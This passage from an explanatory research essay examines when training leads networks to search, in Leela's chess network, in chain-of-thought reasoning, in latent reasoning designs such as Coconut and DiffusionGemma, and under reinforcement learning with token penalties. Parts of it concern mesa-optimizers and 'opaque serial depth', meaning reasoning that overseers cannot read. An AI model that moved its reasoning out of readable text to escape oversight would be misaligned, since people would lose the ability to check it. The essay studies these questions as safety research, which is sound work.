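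Comparing the first two rows would test Vendrov's objection that weight decay favours small weights rather than short programs. If search increased with the penalty on differences but not with weight decay, the deciding factor would be the description of the repeated procedure. Varying diversity alone would do little to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict search when heuristics fail. Varying diversity and depth together would be more useful. If diverse levels produced search in deep networks and heuristics in shallow ones, computation would be the limiting factor.

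Each of the four changes has two settings, which makes 16 combinations, because repeats can also be added to a network with separate layers. With five random starts per combination, the experiment would take 80 training runs. Every run should use reward as its only training signal, so that no network learns from the results of a search.

Researchers could separately measure the effect of the training target by training copies of Leela's policy network on the same positions, some to predict human moves and others to predict the visit counts of a tree search. They could then repeat Cruz's test for rival lines in positions that both kinds of network play equally well. If only the networks trained on visit counts followed both lines, the training target would explain Leela's look-ahead better than a general preference for short programs.

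## How writing out the reasoning changes the cost of search

The chess and Sokoban networks do all their planning in internal activations. A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This allows it to spread a search over many forward passes instead of fitting it into one.

### Text as working memory

A language model generates each token with a separate forward pass through all its layers. The software running the model then adds that token to the end of the text, so the next pass can use the prompt and everything the model has already written.

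Feeding tokens back matters because information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) that a pass can read stored activations from earlier tokens, but a result computed at layer 20 is available only to layers above 20. The model can return that result to the bottom of the network only by writing it out as a token. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

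When a model writes out its reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the text. Over 1,000 tokens, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B become 26,000 layers in sequence. But each token carries little information from one pass to the next. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer of Gemma 3 1B holds 1,152 numbers. The model has to write down what later steps will need or work it out again.

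The text also has to contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been, and did no better than when it answered immediately.

### A search with a dead end

Suppose a prompt lists four one-way connections, A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and asks for a route from A to E. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can. If it gets stuck, it goes back to the last place with an untried branch. A model that tries B before C writes B, D, B, A, C, E.

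| Text so far | What the forward pass has to work out | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A leads to B and C, and neither is in the text yet | B |
| A B | B leads to D, which is new | D |
| A B D | D leads nowhere, and the search came from B | B |
| A B D B | B leads only to D, which is in the text, and the search first came to B from A | A |
| A B D B A | A leads to B, which is in the text, and to C, which is new | C |
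| A B D B A C | C leads to E, which is new and is the goal | E |

Every pass applies the same rule. It looks up the vertices that the current vertex leads to and ignores those already in the text. If any are left, it writes one of them. Otherwise, it writes the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. No pass looks more than one connection ahead, because the text records where the search has been. Together, the passes still search in the narrow sense, since they try the branch through B, find that it fails and try another.

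Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can apply this rule to any directed graph. The start and end of each connection are separate tokens in the prompt, so the first layer copies into each token the one before it. The token for D in B→D then also contains B, and each vertex in the written trace also contains the previous vertex.

The second layer scores the possible moves with two attention heads. The forward head adds points to every vertex that the current one leads to, and subtracts the same number each time a vertex appears in the trace. The backtracking head adds a smaller number of points to a vertex each time the search moved from that vertex to the current one, and subtracts that number each time the search moved the other way. The network sets negative scores from either head to zero, adds the two heads' scores and writes the vertex with the highest total.

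Suppose the forward head adds or subtracts 2 points and the backtracking head adds or subtracts 1. When the trace is A, B, D, B, the forward head gives D 2 points because B connects to it, but subtracts 2 because D is already in the trace. The backtracking head gives D 1 point for the return to B, but subtracts 1 for the earlier move to D. Only A has a point left, so the network goes back to A. At A, C gets 2 points and no other vertex gets any.

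A single layer can do this only if it is very wide. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as the product of its number of heads, its width and its bits of precision. For dense graphs with $N$ vertices, one layer needs a size proportional to $N^2$ just to find where the current vertex leads, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is a million versus about 10,000. The measure describes how much information a layer can deliver to one token, so a smaller size doesn't imply fewer parameters or a shorter running time.

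Additional layers can shorten the text by letting the network look ahead before each move and prefer a new vertex from which the goal is within range. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, three layers look two steps ahead. In the example, this is enough for the network, at A, to find that C leads to E, so it writes only C and E, and the extra layer shortens the text by four tokens. However, this construction lets tokens also attend to later tokens, which standard language models do not allow. It also does not guarantee the shortest route or, in the worst case, a shorter search.

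### What longer reasoning makes possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of steps it writes for an input of $n$ tokens. Some of the limits in the table rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

| Written steps | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ (fixed-depth circuits) |
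| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not find whether a path exists in a directed graph |
| Proportional to $n$ | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Find whether a path exists in a directed graph |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Solve exactly the problems in P |

The last row includes planning with uncertain outcomes, which probably needs too many dependent steps for a single pass. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. This can take an impractical amount of text. The planning problem with 100 states needed about 6.4 million multiply-adds, so the transformer would have to write at least that many tokens. A trained model could do more computation per token, but the theorem does not show how much.

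Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network spreads attention evenly over the tokens with the highest score, and that no token attends to itself. They also assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, and that the network can normalize selected parts of a vector separately. Real models only approximate these conditions.

No fixed limit on the length of written reasoning is enough for every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable limit $r(n)$ of at least $n$ steps and any $\varepsilon > 0$, raising the limit to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ lets transformers solve more problems.

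Li and colleagues proved a similar result about circuits. A fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, using one token for each gate's value. But this transformer stores the list of gates in its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, so its description is about as long as the circuit's. Inputs of different lengths may also need different lists. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is more relevant to the compression argument because it lets a short program run for a long time on the same weights.

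Li and colleagues also tested the advantage of writing out steps on small transformers. One task, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, probably requires serial computation. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. Networks that wrote out the intermediate results could learn the task even with few layers. A third group, which learned to predict the same intermediate results but did not read them back as input, did much worse, so the extra training signal cannot explain the whole advantage.

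### Both costs counted again

When a model writes out its search, the same weights produce every token, so the model does not need a separate copy of each step. If one step fits into a forward pass, the 32-step search in the earlier example takes about 1 million bits instead of 32 million.

Reusing one rule can also reduce the amount of training data needed. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that must identify the right rule in a finite set $\mathcal{F}$. The number of examples it needs grows with $\log |\mathcal{F}|$, the number of bits required to pick out one rule, and does not depend on how many times the model applies the rule before answering. If each of $T$ steps could follow a different rule, the number of examples would grow in proportion to $T$.

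Writing also lets the model get past the cap on computation by producing more tokens, until the text reaches the maximum length the model can handle. In Vendrov's example, a written search could use the full 5 billion multiply-adds on each candidate instead of dividing them among all the candidates. Later tokens take somewhat more computation than earlier ones because each attends to all the text before it, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

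| Method | Bits in the weights | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics in one pass | 20 million | 1 |
| Search in one pass | 32 million | 1 |
| Written search | About 1 million | At least 32 |

The written search takes 32 times as long as the heuristics, but Levin's joint measure of program length and running time would add only 5 bits for that, compared with the 19 million bits the search saves. A developer who pays for every token might still prefer the heuristics, especially for easy questions.

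The compute needed for each token also limits how widely a model can search. Listing every final position of a four-move search in chess would take at least 810,000 tokens. But a written search can prune, because each step can use the results of earlier ones. Heuristics can also narrow the search. If they limit it to three moves at each turn, the tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions, and a depth-first trace that enters and leaves each one takes 240 tokens.

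Hubinger and colleagues could therefore be right that training favours short descriptions, even if Vendrov is right that a single forward pass has too little computation for much search. If both are right, training would tend to produce heuristics inside each pass and search in the text the model writes, with the heuristics proposing and judging each step.

### Where this inference could fail

This accounting favours any procedure that repeats a step, including those that don't compare alternatives, such as long division. Writing helps search in particular only when the model cannot tell in advance which branch will succeed. If good heuristics identify the right branch immediately, a written search just uses more tokens.

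Errors also accumulate over long chains. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Backtracking lets it recover from choosing a bad branch, but not necessarily from misreading which branches it has already tried.

A short rule may also be hard to find. The bound of $\log |\mathcal{F}|$ holds even if the training examples contain only questions and final answers, but it assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits them. Joshi and colleagues show that finding one can be computationally intractable from answers alone, even where complete chains of reasoning make it easy. They also derive bounds from the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. Under these bounds, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $T$ when learning from answers alone, but grows at most with $\log T$ when learning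 from complete chains.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find the two-layer search, but their proof relies on complete traces and makes the task easier in other ways. They fixed the first layer and trained only the weights that determine where the second layer's heads attend. All the training examples used one graph with its vertices renamed, and showed a search visiting each neighbour of a central vertex in turn and coming back. The initial weights also mattered, because if they were all equal, the backtracking head might never become active.

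Under these conditions, the network's error falls towards zero on every graph with the same number of vertices, including graphs with completely different connections. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the network eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test states, which came from 300 random graphs. This is good evidence that a network can learn a general search rule from examples of search, but not that a network trained only on answers would begin to search.

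### Depth without readable text

Reusing weights reduces description length, and feeding results back into the network adds depth. Neither requires the results to be words. If these effects favour written search, they should also favour search in designs that feed back vectors, which people cannot read directly.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built such a design, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. While reasoning, Coconut uses the vector from the last layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. In the small graph, a written search has to choose between B and C after A. A continuous thought could represent both, and the next could represent D and E, so the model could find the goal in two steps by breadth-first search.

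Hao and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2 on logic puzzles of up to six steps, based on directed graphs. Models that reasoned in words often used connections that didn't exist or ended at the wrong place. Coconut made fewer of these mistakes and became more accurate as it replaced more written steps with continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues concluded that it kept several possible next steps open and gradually eliminated the wrong ones.

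Later work casts doubt on how general this is. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) notes that the theoretical support for parallel search comes mainly from simplified settings, and says it is unclear how far such search emerges in practical systems. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to decode a continuous thought that doesn't affect the answer, because the model can take a shortcut from the prompt or settle on an answer beforehand. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues on causal grounds that latent reasoning in chess depends more on the weights than on the thoughts as a scratchpad. If so, training with continuous thoughts may mainly improve what the network stores, which would be amortization.

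Coconut is also harder to train than a model that writes out its reasoning. A standard transformer can learn from every token of a written example in parallel, but Coconut has to compute its thoughts one after another, so $n$ thoughts require $n + 1$ forward passes. There are also no examples of good continuous thoughts to imitate, so Hao and colleagues started with written reasoning and replaced it with continuous thoughts one step at a time.

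Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and combines it with the top-layer vector to form the next input. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Over $T$ tokens, the longest chain of computation is about as deep as before, but much more information can pass from one token to the next. While searching, the model could carry forward a list of visited vertices or a score for each branch without writing it down.

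To keep training parallel, Wang and colleagues ran the whole text through the network up to three times, each time using the vectors from the previous run. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best version solved 73.1% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 68.4% for a standard model trained on the same number of tokens. The best version used 1.5 times as much computation as the standard model in the main stage of training and read each prompt twice.

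Before that further training, these models often wrote shorter reasoning, as we would expect if they did some of their work in the vectors. The effect was weaker afterwards, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the example solutions taught the models to write out every step again.

Text diffusion models feed back a whole block of text at once. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in each of a series of forward passes. It carries the current tokens and a vector for each position from one pass to the next, so it can keep several options open for a word or change an early word because of a later one.

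The table compares these designs for a hypothetical model with 26 layers. The last column gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth, in whole layers.

| Design | What each step feeds back | Layers in sequence | Layers between readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 1,000 tokens | A token | 26,000 | 26 |
| Continuous thoughts, 1,000 steps | A vector | 26,000 | 26,000 |
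| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | A token and a vector | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Text diffusion, 48 steps | A block of tokens and vectors | 1,248 | 1,248, or 26 if the intermediate states are readable |

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound of 608,016 on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the intermediate states count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the standard model's. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce its depth to about a third of that figure.

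Engels and colleagues argue that the states are largely readable. When they restricted the vectors to information about the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Sheffield and colleagues still count the states as opaque because the vectors, unlike text, never had to resemble human language. They also expect this kind of analysis to become less effective as models grow.

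So far, DiffusionGemma seems to make little use of its extra depth for search. When Engels and colleagues examined the likely tokens at intermediate steps, most of the confident ones were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. They also found some cases of more complicated reasoning between steps, including answers that appeared before the reasoning that should have led to them.

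## What training does with search that can be written out

A language model that could write out a search may never do so. Most published text gives the solution to a problem without the failed attempts, so a model trained on such text has few examples of backtracking to learn from. Whether a model searches in writing depends on its training data and on what later training rewards.

### Search learned from examples

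Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, supplied the missing examples of search. In their task, Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers ran 12 simple search programs on 500,000 problems and recorded everything the programs tried, including dead ends. They trained one network with 250 million parameters to predict these records and another of the same design to predict only the best solutions.

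The network trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the other network. It did better despite seeing far fewer correct answers, since only 57% of the recorded searches had reached a solution. After more training on feedback about its own attempts, it also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 programs had solved.

Imitation can therefore produce search when the data contain it. But the researchers chose those data, so the experiment doesn't show that training favours search when a model can solve problems in other ways.

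### Search learned from reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on examples of reasoning. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on the reasoning's content or length, although there was a maximum length.

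For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scored each response against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$. Training makes responses with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct response scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question.

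Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on but became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts are weak evidence of search because longer responses contain more of most words, and the surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts a step as backtracking only if it abandons a failed line of reasoning for another, which excludes checking a result.

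Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked directly for backtracking and checking. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already backtracked and checked its work fairly often, while Llama rarely did either.

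To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked solutions that included backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when every worked solution ended in a wrong answer, so it must have benefited from the method of reasoning rather than the answers. Llama improved little when the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, which rules out extra tokens as the explanation.

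When the examples showed four behaviours, reward strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This is good evidence that reward favours written search in a task like Countdown, where it's hard to tell in advance which combination of numbers and operations will work. Other tasks might favour other behaviours.

### Whether reward creates search or amplifies it

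If Llama needed examples before it could benefit from reinforcement learning, such training may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

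Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) succeeds 2% of the time on each of two problems. With 128 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average success rate rises from 2% to 50% with one attempt but falls from 92% to 50% with 128.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's responses to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved from a school mathematics set, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

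The result can also be read as amortization. Sampling many responses and keeping one that passes a check is a search, carried out by software around the model. By raising the success rate from 2% to 50%, training does about 4.6 bits of this selection in advance, so the software doesn't have to do it for each question.

In later experiments, reinforcement learning did more under some conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all the data their small models were trained on. They pretrained the models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On problems like those in pretraining, it improved the first attempt but not pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only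 occasionally, pass@128 also rose on longer problems. Training on much harder problems didn't have this effect, as one would expect if the models rarely wrote a correct response to reinforce.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when the model had already learned from correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its first attempt. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it also raised pass@32, the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts. Some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning may therefore come from earlier training.

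Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest case of a new procedure in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a grammar whose rules replace one string of letters with another, such as "dff" with "b", and pretrained a small transformer on chains of single replacements. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every replacement would take more than 256 tokens.

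The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several replacements into one. For example, it could turn "bae" into "a" without writing the intermediate string "bc". Reinforcement learning seldom produced merged steps unless the pretraining data included sustained chains of reductions, even when the overall share of reductions was similar.

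This counts against the view that reward can only make complete solutions more frequent. It's much weaker evidence that reward creates search, because a merged replacement shortens a chain of steps without comparing alternatives. For backtracking, the comparison of Qwen and Llama supports the view that reward amplifies existing behavior. Reward made backtracking common in models that already did it or had just seen examples, which is what we'd expect if reinforcement learning can't increase a trait that appears in none of the model's responses.

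Both sides rely on imperfect measures. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that success over many attempts is only a rough proxy for what a base model can do. A behaviour that never appears in 1,024 attempts might appear in a million. An increase in backtracking is also hard to interpret. In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning matched each problem to the reasoning pattern that suited it, so the share of each pattern depended on the mix of problems. A model might therefore backtrack more after training because its developers chose problems on which backtracking helps.

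### How much of the text compares alternatives

A model can reason at length without searching much. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next. In over 90% of these comparisons the model confirmed the answer it had, and changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

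This underestimates search because it leaves out everything before the first answer. A model that gives up on three approaches and succeeds with the fourth may reach only one answer, and Kang and colleagues would count all of that as forward reasoning. They do show that much of the checking after the first answer is redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers interrupted five models to ask for a trial answer and found that 41–52% of the reasoning came after the trial answer first matched the final one.

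Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activations. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from the activations, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the model had settled on an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' and the second model's predictions improved at nearly the same rate. The difference in rates averaged 0.012 on the science questions, compared with 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions.

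Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's internal confidence. These passages are therefore usually a sign of real uncertainty, although the results were inconsistent on whether the confidence changed at the same point in the text. Together, these studies suggest that models compare alternatives in writing, mostly on hard questions, and that a lot of the text around these comparisons changes nothing.

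DeepSeek's reward may explain some of this excess, because it didn't penalize unnecessary checking as long as the response stayed under the maximum length.

### A price on tokens

Developers can add a price by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. In its simplest form, the reward for a response of $n$ tokens is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda n$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Suppose a short search takes 1,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time, while a longer one takes 3,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time.

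| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Average reward, short search | Average reward, long search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The longer search gains 0.10 in accuracy for 2,000 extra tokens, so it's worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.00005 per token. The threshold differs from question to question. If the longer search raised accuracy from 10% to 50% on a hard question, it would be worthwhile at any penalty below 0.0002 per token. On an easy question that both searches always get right, the shorter search is better under any penalty. A well-chosen penalty should therefore remove redundant checking and leave search on hard questions, provided the model can tell which questions are hard.

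GRPO complicates this, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If all the responses to a question are correct, their rewards differ only in length, and $\lambda$ cancels out:

$$A_i = \frac{\text{mean}(n) - n_i}{\text{std}(n)}$$

If half the responses have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000, the short ones score +1 and the long ones −1, however small the penalty is. The same happens if all the responses are wrong. Even a tiny penalty would therefore train the model to stop sooner on questions it can't yet solve, which may be the ones that need a longer search. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct responses.

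Training can shorten searches without making them less accurate. In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues improved their Countdown network in two ways. One used a reward based on both correctness and length, and the other retrained the network repeatedly on its own correct solutions. Accuracy rose by about 6 points with the first method and 5 with the second, and both networks found solutions after visiting fewer states. The second method had no length term, so searches can get shorter without a length penalty. A network that gets better at choosing which branch to try first will also finish sooner.

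Stopping models early suggests how much text a penalty could remove. Kang and colleagues cut off a model's checking after it had produced an answer, which saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Boppana and colleagues stopped a model once their probe was confident of its answer. At similar accuracy, this saved up to 80% of tokens on general knowledge but only 30% on graduate science. Both teams stopped models that were already trained, though, and training with a penalty might remove different parts of the reasoning.

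There is less direct evidence about backtracking. A proper test would train the same model with and without a penalty and count how often each version abandons an approach, separately for easy and hard questions. *AALC* (2025), which presents a method for controlling accuracy and length together, classifies backtracking, checking and enumerating options separately, which would suit such a test. In the most extreme case, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned models on control examples with no written reasoning, and even Qwen then stopped backtracking and checking during reinforcement learning. Training on bare answers can therefore remove behaviour that later reward would have amplified.

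### Moving written search back into the weights

Training can put a written search back into the weights in more than one form. In the usual kind of distillation, a small model learns to imitate the full reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its base model. The distilled model solved more problems, and it kept its advantage when both models had many attempts at each problem. Unlike reinforcement learning in their experiments, distillation added abilities that the base model seemed to lack. A model trained this way has stored the search procedure in its weights, but it still writes its searches out.

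Training on short answers stores the results instead, which is amortization in the sense used for the chess network. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) tests this on models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on concise, correct answers. The model averaged 69.1% accuracy on 20 benchmarks, with about 30 tokens per response. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size that reasons at length, averaged 70.4% with 1,284 tokens per response, and used 35 times as much computation per correct answer.

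The two models differ in much more than the length of their training answers, so this doesn't prove that the concise one learned to search internally. Many questions about images may not need search at all. Longer reasoning still beat concise answers in four of eight skill groups among models with about 2 billion parameters, and in one of eight among those with 4 billion. The concise and reasoning models each got some questions right that the other got wrong.

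Reinforcement learning can also move part of a search into the weights. Late in training on Countdown, Qwen stopped writing judgements such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It still wrote out the alternatives, but now evaluated them without words. This is close to how one would expect the work to be divided if searching in text and applying heuristics in a forward pass both take little compute.

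The merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are another example, and they generalized to some extent. In a second experiment, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits under a tight token limit. It applied the merged steps correctly when the variables had new names, and in seven of nine circuits it correctly used a related step that training had never required.

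Amortization is riskier when a problem is unlike those in training. Leela's policy network, for example, was trained on the results of tree search but rejected many winning sacrifices that the search found easily. A model that answers immediately also has no written record of failed attempts that it could backtrack from.

A penalty on tokens can hide this loss. Suppose 90% of questions are familiar, and a model gets 95% of them right whether it answers in 30 tokens or searches for 1,300. On the other 10%, it gets 20% right with a short answer and 60% with a search. Searching raises overall accuracy from 87.5% to 91.5%, so always searching is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.00003 per token. On the unfamiliar questions alone, searching is worthwhile at up to ten times that penalty. Between those two penalties, training would keep search only if the model could recognise when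 a question was unfamiliar. Otherwise, accuracy would fall by 40 points on unfamiliar questions but only 4 points overall.

### Whether written search replaces inner search

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building a search procedure, such as tree search, into the system around the network. The network would then supply only the objective, and the stronger the built-in search was, the less the network would gain by searching internally. By analogy, a model that can write out its search should gain less from searching within a forward pass.

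The analogy is imperfect because no one programs the search that a language model writes out. The model's own output determines what to try and when to backtrack. If the whole loop counts as the learned algorithm, then the written search is also learned, and the model may be a mesa-optimizer even if no single pass searches. The prediction of less search can therefore apply only to computation within each pass.

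The contrary view is that practice at written search also improves internal look-ahead. A model searches better if it can tell which branch is promising before writing anything about it, so reward should strengthen whatever computation makes that judgement. Leela's policy network gives this some support, because it looks ahead even though it works alongside a built-in tree search. But the network was also trained to predict that search's results, which increases the need for internal look-ahead, whereas just having a search available may reduce it.

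Evidence from language models is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same, and the only detectable change was concentrated at the final answer. This counts against the idea that written practice always reshapes internal computation. However, the model was small, and recognising an error is different from looking ahead.

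Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth time the answer appeared, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longer solutions led to accuracy about 4 points higher, and nearly all of the gain was in the models' first answers, not in later corrections. This could mean that the models improved within a single pass, but they still wrote out their reasoning before the first answer, so the improvement could be in that text instead.

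The merged replacements are stronger evidence, since the model got the right result without writing the intermediate strings. They appeared when the token limit restricted written steps, which suggests that which prediction holds depends on how much training discourages written text. Without a token penalty, a model gains from internal look-ahead only if it makes the answer more accurate. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, look-ahead that saves 500 tokens also adds 0.025 to the reward. Even in the merged replacements, though, the model learned to do a chain of steps at once, not to compare alternatives.

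Trends in what models can do without written reasoning can't settle the matter, because newer models also differ in size and data. A better experiment would start four copies of one model from the same checkpoint and train three of them on graph problems that require a known amount of look-ahead. The first would write freely, the second would be penalized for each token, and the third would always answer immediately. The fourth would get no training on graphs. All four would then need the same brief practice at answering without written reasoning, so that unfamiliarity with the format didn't distort the results.

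When both copies have to answer immediately, the copy that wrote freely should do no better than the untrained one if written search replaces inner search, but should solve problems that need more steps if written practice trains inner look-ahead. Better heuristics could produce the same improvement, so researchers would also have to trace how each copy reaches its answers, as Saparov and colleagues did for path merging.
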